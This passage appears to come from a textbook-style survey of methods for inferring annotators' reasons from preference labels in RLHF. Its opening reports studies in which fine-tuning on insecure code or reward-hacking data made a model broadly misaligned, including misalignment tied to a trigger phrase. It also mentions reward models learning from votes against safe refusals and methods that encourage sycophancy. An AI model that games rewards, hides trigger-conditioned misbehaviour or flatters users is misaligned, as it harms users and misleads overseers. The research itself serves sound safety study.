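The researchers then studied emergent misalignment using three datasets. One contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and the third contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for solos on an out-of-tune recorder. Training on each of them made GPT-4.1 more misaligned in general, while training on similar datasets without the odd or harmful behaviour did not. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost completely prevented the wider misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour,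 including writing insecure code.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction explains away the apparent malice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of assistants are malicious and write insecure code 90% of the time, while the rest do so 1% of the time. An insecure program then raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 48%. If an instruction would make any assistant write insecure code 90% of the time, the same program leaves the probability at 1%. Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation, but Tan and colleagues propose that something similar happens. They suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole.

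Several of their tests support this account. An explanation worked better when it fitted the pattern in the data. On the insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention them failed. In another test, they trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs with a trigger phrase in the prompt and 6,000 secure ones without it. The model was misaligned only when the prompt contained the trigger. During training, an instruction saying that the model was evil had much less effect than one saying that it was evil only when an unusual token appeared.

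The protection is incomplete, since instructions such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in the treated models. Tan and colleagues can't fully explain why. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the added instructions often fail to produce the bad behaviour in a model before fine-tuning, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. This matters because instructions that produce the behaviour more strongly tend to be better at preventing its spread, according to the paper's account of a 2025 finding by Wichers and colleagues.

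These results bear on human feedback only indirectly. The models learned by imitating example answers, whereas a reward model learns from comparisons, and their task did not require them to infer what an annotator values. The researchers also supplied the explanation, which did not have to be the real reason for the behaviour, since the same instruction about malice worked on harmless remarks about music. The experiments show that an implied reason can change what a model learns from identical answers, but not that a model will infer the true reason without help. A closer test would add a statement to a reward model's training input that the annotator could not check the facts, then measure whether the model still preferred confident answers with errors.

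## Reading out and asking for reasons in words

An annotator who picked the confident answers because she thought they were more accurate could say so, but most preference datasets contain no such explanation. Some researchers therefore try to infer the reasons from the existing labels and answers. Others ask annotators for their reasons while they label. A third group trains annotators to label in the way the learner already assumes, instead of trying to find out their reasons.

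### Finding the features that predict labels

Sharma and colleagues chose their 23 features in advance, so they could not have found a preference they had not thought of. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the features from the data. Its method first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the answer's meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the two answers differ, but people cannot interpret its numbers directly.

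A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then represents this difference using 32 features, only about four of which are non-zero for a typical pair. Because the network has to reconstruct the original difference from those few numbers, it learns features that capture common ways two answers differ. A positive value means the first answer has more of the feature, and a negative value means the second does.

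To name each feature, a language model reads five pairs with high values on it and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". Another model then judges which answer better fits that description in each of 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep a description only if those judgements correlate with the feature's values, and on average about 20 of the 32 features passed this test. A regression of the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

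They applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena, where users vote for one of two chatbots), Community Alignment, hh-rlhf, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture, and a collection of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. The table shows how some features related to confidence changed the predicted win rate, in percentage points.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate |
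|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Says that the answer depends on the person and the circumstances | +1 |

Confidence therefore helps an answer in some datasets and hurts it in others. Developers commonly pool several datasets, so they may be mixing labels that favor confidence with labels that penalize it.

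A dataset can reveal a preference only if the answers in a pair differ in the relevant way. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instructions, but PRISM's answers came from many models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from asking one model for four answers with diverse values, so they differed more in content. If both answers in every pair sound equally confident, the labels can't show whether annotators prefer confident answers.

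On average, the features improved on guessing by 67% as much as a fine-tuned reward model did. The figure was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for hh-rlhf, so the features leave most of what predicts the labels in hh-rlhf unexplained. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. In the running example, their method could show that confident answers tend to win, but probably not that those answers contain errors.

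### Votes against refusals

Refusing the user's request was the strongest predictor of votes on LMArena. An answer that refused had a predicted win rate 31 percentage points lower than one whose rival refused. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the most extreme values for this feature and found that the refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests, and that the other answer often supplied unsafe content. Users overwhelmingly voted for the less safe answer.

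The researchers trained a small reward model on these votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It got 8.9% right, well below the 25% expected from guessing. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again. This time it got 46.2% right, and its accuracy on other subjects did not change significantly.

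The second reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the experiment did not include training a chatbot with it. But the experiment shows that a readable feature can help a developer find the labels that cause a problem. The same corrections also changed the chatbots' rankings on LMArena. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gained 112 points on the chess-style rating scale.

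Reversing a label replaces the user's judgement with the researcher's. A user who voted against a refusal may have wanted the content, been testing how far the chatbot would go, or disliked being lectured. Reversing the label treats all three reasons alike. That is reasonable if the developer is using labels to extend its own safety policy, as in Coyne's extension model, but the developer cannot then claim that the corrected labels show what users prefer.

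### Compressing labels into principles

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model gives feedback by applying them. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reverse this process, starting with labels and looking for a constitution of at most n principles that leads a language model to reproduce as many of those labels as possible.

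Their algorithm shows a language model one pair of answers at a time, with the annotator's choice, and asks for principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to every pair in the dataset, recording whether the principle favours the first answer, favours the second or is irrelevant. The algorithm discards principles that predict more choices incorrectly than correctly or apply to less than 10% of the pairs, and ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions.

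A language model may already share the annotators' preferences and reproduce their labels without a constitution, which makes it hard to test whether the constitution helps. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed the labels in a set of human comparisons from AlpacaEval. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. With principles extracted from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on 65 new pairs. In a larger test, with 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, agreement rose from 34% to 61%. The principles must have carried information about the labels, since the model's default preferences favored the opposite answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same principles, so the score also depends on how well a model can follow rules that conflict with its defaults.

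The method can also suggest why groups differ. Earlier work on PRISM found that people born in one region ranked the model Mistral 7B unusually highly, and people born in another ranked Llama 2 7B unusually low, but it didn't explain either result. The extracted principles suggested that the first group liked concise answers and that the second often wanted more detail. These hypotheses still need testing, because the constitutions came from only 30 and 80 pairs, and no pairs were held back to check them.

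Individual principles often explain little about the labels. On Chatbot Arena, choosing the answer that takes "a definitive stance without nuance" matched the label in 57% of the pairs where the principle applied, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.29. On PRISM, it matched in 49%, which is about chance.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the ten strongest features or principles from each method per dataset. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles captured the votes against refusals on LMArena. But when they put both sets into one regression, many principles added information beyond the features, and on PKU-SafeRLHF more principles than features remained significant. The principles tended to be broader, such as "answers the question directly",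 while the features described specific habits.

### A reason for either answer

In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) ask a language model who would prefer each answer to a prompt and why, a task they call persona inference. The model reads the prompt and two answers, then writes a one-sentence description of a user who would prefer a given one, such as someone who is direct and wants concise information. It does this once for the answer that annotators chose and once for the one they rejected.

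They tested nine language models on 300 pairs from each of four datasets. To check a description, they gave it to GPT-4o without saying which answer it was meant to explain, and asked which answer such a person would prefer. GPT-4o picked the intended answer for 91% of the descriptions by Llama 3.1 405B, the best openly available model they tested. Llama's accuracy was only six percentage points lower for rejected answers than for chosen ones. Three PhD students rated a sample of descriptions and found those for both chosen and rejected answers plausible, although they thought users who would prefer the rejected answers were somewhat less common.

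This is useful for building systems that adapt to different people. Balepur and colleagues added the descriptions to the training data and trained a smaller model to write an answer for a given kind of user. Eight students wrote 144 descriptions of their own and rated the resulting answers. On one of the two datasets, training with descriptions made the model significantly better at adapting to the students' needs than training on the same comparisons without them. On the other, the improvement was small. A description can help even if it doesn't fit the original annotator, as long as it fits somebody and the answer suits that person. The method can encourage sycophancy, since the trained model tailors its answers to whatever description it receives.

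The same result is a warning for attempts to recover an annotator's own reason. If a language model can explain the choice she didn't make almost as convincingly as the one she did, a convincing explanation is weak evidence of her actual reason. Even a simple choice can have several possible reasons. Balepur and colleagues point out that someone who prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak" as a dinner suggestion may be a vegetarian, like enthusiasm or like short answers.

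### Does a reason have to be the cause?

Any method that infers reasons from existing labels can pick out a reason that predicts a choice but didn't cause it. Suppose an annotator cares only about how relevant an answer is to the question. If the confident answer is also the more relevant one in 80 of 100 pairs, "prefers confident answers" will predict 80% of her labels, even though she would make the same choices if none of the answers sounded confident. A regression that included relevance would reveal the mistake, but only if someone had thought to measure relevance or the autoencoder had found it.

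Both research teams accept this. Findeis and colleagues say that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well and that no one can claim that any of them reconstructs a person's reasoning. Movva and colleagues also can't be sure that their features influenced anyone, but they argue that a reward model will learn a feature that predicts the labels whether or not the feature caused them. Correlation is the right thing to measure if the goal is to find out what a reward model is likely to learn from a dataset.

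The reply is sound but incomplete, because the developer still has to decide what to do about the feature, and that often depends on why annotators reacted to it as they did. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. Indifference to the environment seems an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. A reward model could still learn to penalise it everywhere, including in answers to people who had asked about it. That would be faithful to the annotators if they disliked the topic itself, but if they disliked its irrelevance, the dataset needs more questions where the topic belongs.

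Annotators' own explanations provide a partial check. Some people in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose an answer, and the autoencoder wasn't given these explanations. Movva and colleagues used a language model to compare 5,000 of them with the features active in each pair. In 60% of cases, the explanation matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. This difference suggests that the features often reflect what people had in mind, but the 33% match rate for inactive features shows that the test for a match was loose. People can also be wrong about their own reasons, as the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977.

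A stronger test would be to change one feature at a time, for example by rewriting an answer so that only its tone differs, and see whether the choice changes.

### Turning weights into words

People can object to a system's inferences if they can see them. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built a method that expresses its inferences in sentences that people can edit. They give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume that she liked the small classes, not that she prefers names near the start of the alphabet. A standard preference model lacks this common sense and treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason.

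Language models do have some of this common sense when they write about choices, so the method begins by asking a model for reasons. It has five steps.

1. It samples 100 pairs of options from the domain, such as films, including both similar and very different pairs.
2. A language model writes five reasons for choosing each option in each pair.
3. The model groups the reasons into themes and condenses these into 10 or 15 dimensions. Each has a name and a description of both ends. "Emotional depth", for example, runs from emotionally neutral films to highly emotional ones.
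4. For each dimension, the model compares pairs of options and judges which has more of it. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these judgements into a score for every option.
5. A regression finds the direction in the embedding space that best predicts those scores.

Each option starts as an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and 20 choices from one person are too few to determine 4,096 weights. After the last step, the learner uses only the named directions, which leaves 10 weights to estimate. The language model supplies the candidate reasons, and the learner estimates how much each one matters to the person from her choices.

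The sentences come next. After each choice, the system picks the three dimensions on which the options differ most and states what the choice seems to imply, for example "You prioritize moral integrity". In one version, the person affirms or removes each statement. In the other, she can move it along a five-point scale, which for films runs from "prefer to skip" to "love". The learner averages these responses into a set of weights, θ̄, and looks for the weights θ that minimise

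−Σ log P(her choice | θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is small when θ predicts her choices well. The second keeps the weights from growing too large, and the third pulls them towards the ones her edits suggest. μ sets how strongly her edits influence the learned weights.

Suppose, in the running example, that the confident answer always looks more accurate to the annotator by the same amount, so the two features vary together. Her 70 choices then determine only the sum of their weights, 0.85, and the second term would divide it equally, at about 0.42 each. If she removes "You like a confident tone" and affirms "You value accuracy", the third term shifts the weights to about 0.12 for tone and 0.73 for accuracy, provided λ and μ are both small and μ is much larger than λ. The learner still predicts 70 confident choices but now attributes most of them to accuracy. It can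 then use a fact-check, which shows that the hedged answers are the accurate ones.

But the annotator would first need the right statements to edit. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to chatbot answers, it produced 15 dimensions, including conciseness, structure, clarity and emotional resonance, but not accuracy or confidence. An annotator whose choice depended on either could not have used that list to tell the system why.

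### What people's edits added

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two experiments with preregistered hypotheses. In one, 450 people chose the more ethical or understandable action in everyday moral dilemmas. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch right now. Everyone made 20 choices. About a third of each group saw no statements, a third could affirm or remove statements, and a third could adjust statements on the scale.

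For people who saw no statements, the researchers compared the named dimensions with the same number of random directions. For the others, they compared the named dimensions with and without the edits. The table shows the percentage-point gain in accuracy when the model predicted each choice from the person's other choices. It also shows how much people preferred the written summary of their tastes that used their edits. This was measured on a six-point scale, where positive numbers favour that summary.

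| Comparison | Dilemmas: accuracy | Dilemmas: summary | Films: accuracy | Films: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random directions | +8.1 | – | +6.8 | – |
| Adding affirmed or removed statements | +4.5 | +0.47 | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Adding statements adjusted on the scale | +2.3 | +0.64 | +2.6 | +1.37 |

A gain of 8.1 points means predicting about 1.6 more choices correctly out of 20. But random directions are easy to beat, because they ignore most of the ways the options vary. Wojtowicz and colleagues also used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the ten directions along which the options vary most. These unnamed directions predicted people's film choices about as well as the named dimensions did, and their moral choices somewhat less well. The names therefore seem to matter less for prediction than for letting people respond.

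The responses improved accuracy in three of the four cases, but part of that gain may not come from the edits. A person who affirms every statement gives the system no information beyond what it had already inferred from her choices, yet her affirmations still create a θ̄ that summarises those choices and influences the weights. The comparison model had no such summary. Comparing people's real responses with a version that affirmed every statement automatically would isolate the effect of the edits.

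The results for films are the most puzzling, because affirming and removing statements didn't improve accuracy, yet people clearly preferred the edited summaries. They may just have liked seeing their own corrections repeated. Or the summaries may have described their lasting tastes better than their choices did, since someone who loves suspense may still want a comedy tonight. In that case, the edited summary would be closer to what the person values even though it predicted her choices no better. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

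The summaries people preferred also came from a model with different settings from those behind the accuracy figures. During the experiment, the researchers had set μ high, so that the edits counted heavily. They later chose settings that predicted better and tested them on other participants. At the original settings, the edits improved accuracy only slightly, by at most 1.8 points, and only that result, for affirmed or removed statements about dilemmas, was statistically significant.

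Edits helped most after the first few choices, when the learner had little other information. They are therefore promising when each label is expensive, but less so for a developer who already has hundreds of labels from each person.

### Asking which features mattered

A simpler approach is to ask the annotator after each comparison which features of the answers affected their choice. How much a learner can infer from the reply depends on how it interprets the features the annotator doesn't mention.

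Suppose a person giving feedback might care about any of ten features, which gives 1,024 possible combinations. She says that accuracy and tone mattered. A learner that takes her literally keeps the 256 combinations that include both, because any of the other eight features might also have mattered. A pragmatic learner assumes that she would have mentioned anything important, so it rules out the other eight features too. That leaves one combination, and most of the information comes from what she didn't mention.

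This is again the choice between literal and pedagogic readings, with the same risk. Someone who names the first two features that come to mind may still care about the others. If length matters to her but she forgot to mention it, a pragmatic learner will set its weight to zero, while a literal one will remain unsure and can learn from her later choices. A designer could reduce the risk by asking about each feature separately, which would distinguish the features she doesn't care about from those she didn't think of, but answering ten questions per comparison would soon become tiring.

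Asking people for their reasons has a clear advantage when those reasons are hard to guess. In Balepur and colleagues' tests, the language models did worst on vocabulary memory aids, where they had to work out why one aid would help a student more than another. The researchers suggest that specialised fields may require asking people directly.

A stated reason is also useful when it is factually wrong. If the annotator says "I chose this one because it's more accurate" about the confident answer, she is mistaken about the answer but may be right that she wants accuracy. A developer who checks the facts can then use her reason to prefer the hedged answer, even though she labelled the confident one as better. The developer has to treat her words as evidence of what she wants, not of which answer is accurate.

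### Changing how people label

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, try to make people conform to a feedback model rather than find a model that fits people. They point out that even a perfect description of how people choose might be inconvenient to learn from, and that a developer might prefer labels that follow a simpler rule.

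They worked with short segments of driving in a video game and three rules for comparing them: partial return, regret and change in expected return. The third rule adds the rewards inside a segment to any improvement in the driver's prospects. It differs from regret when luck plays a part. Buying the winning lottery ticket in the earlier example has a regret of 1, because it was a bad decision, but a change in expected return of 98, because it turned out well.

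| Intervention | What changes for the annotator | Effect on her labels |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | She sees each segment's regret or partial return before choosing | They closely follow whichever rule the numbers represent |
| Training | She learns to apply one rule before she starts | They closely follow the rule she learned |
| Rewording the question | She reads a different question and gets no other help | They move towards the intended rule, but significantly only for some rules in some settings |

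Showing the numbers can only be a proof of concept, since a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward function. The other two interventions are practical. Rewording takes almost no effort but had the least reliable effect. Training worked well in the task where people learned the rule, but when they had to apply it to a new task in a follow-up experiment, their labels showed no sign of following one of the rules. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that applying a rule to a new task was too tiring. This could be a serious problem for annotators who compare chatbot answers, because they move to a new subject every few minutes.

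The three rules hardly differ when annotators compare single replies, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to matter more as developers start training chatbots on longer tasks.

### Does training change the values it is meant to reveal?

A developer who trains annotators may end up measuring the effects of the training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues respond that they try to change only how people use their reward function to compare segments, not the function itself. In their experiments, the underlying rewards stayed fixed. For instance, the vehicle gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 1 for every move, and practice with regret would not change those values.

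But someone judging chatbot answers has her own values, so the experiments can't show whether training would change them. Training could also hide her values without changing them. Suppose she can see the errors and values accuracy at 3 and a confident tone at 0.85. She picks a hedged, correct answer over a confident, wrong one about 90% of the time. After a course that teaches her to compare answers by accuracy, she ignores tone and picks the correct answer 95% of the time. Her labels are now more consistent and fit the developer's model better, but the learner wrongly infers that she doesn't care about tone.

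The distinction between having values and using them is least clear for what Ghafouri and colleagues call constructed preferences, because there may be no earlier value for the training to leave unchanged.

A defender of training annotators can reply that labels from untrained annotators aren't neutral either. Every question draws attention to something, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their judgements once they believed a system would learn from them. If the interface will influence the labels anyway, it seems better to choose the influence deliberately. This argument is more convincing for training that corrects a mistake, such as teaching annotators to check a claim before they rate it, than for training that tells them which qualities to count.

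A developer could investigate the effect of training annotators by training half of them, building one chatbot from each half's labels, and letting everyone use both without knowing which is which. If both halves preferred the chatbot built from the trained annotators' labels, the training probably helped people express what they already wanted. If both preferred the other chatbot, the training probably hid something they cared about. If only the trained half preferred the chatbot built from their labels, the training may have changed what they want.
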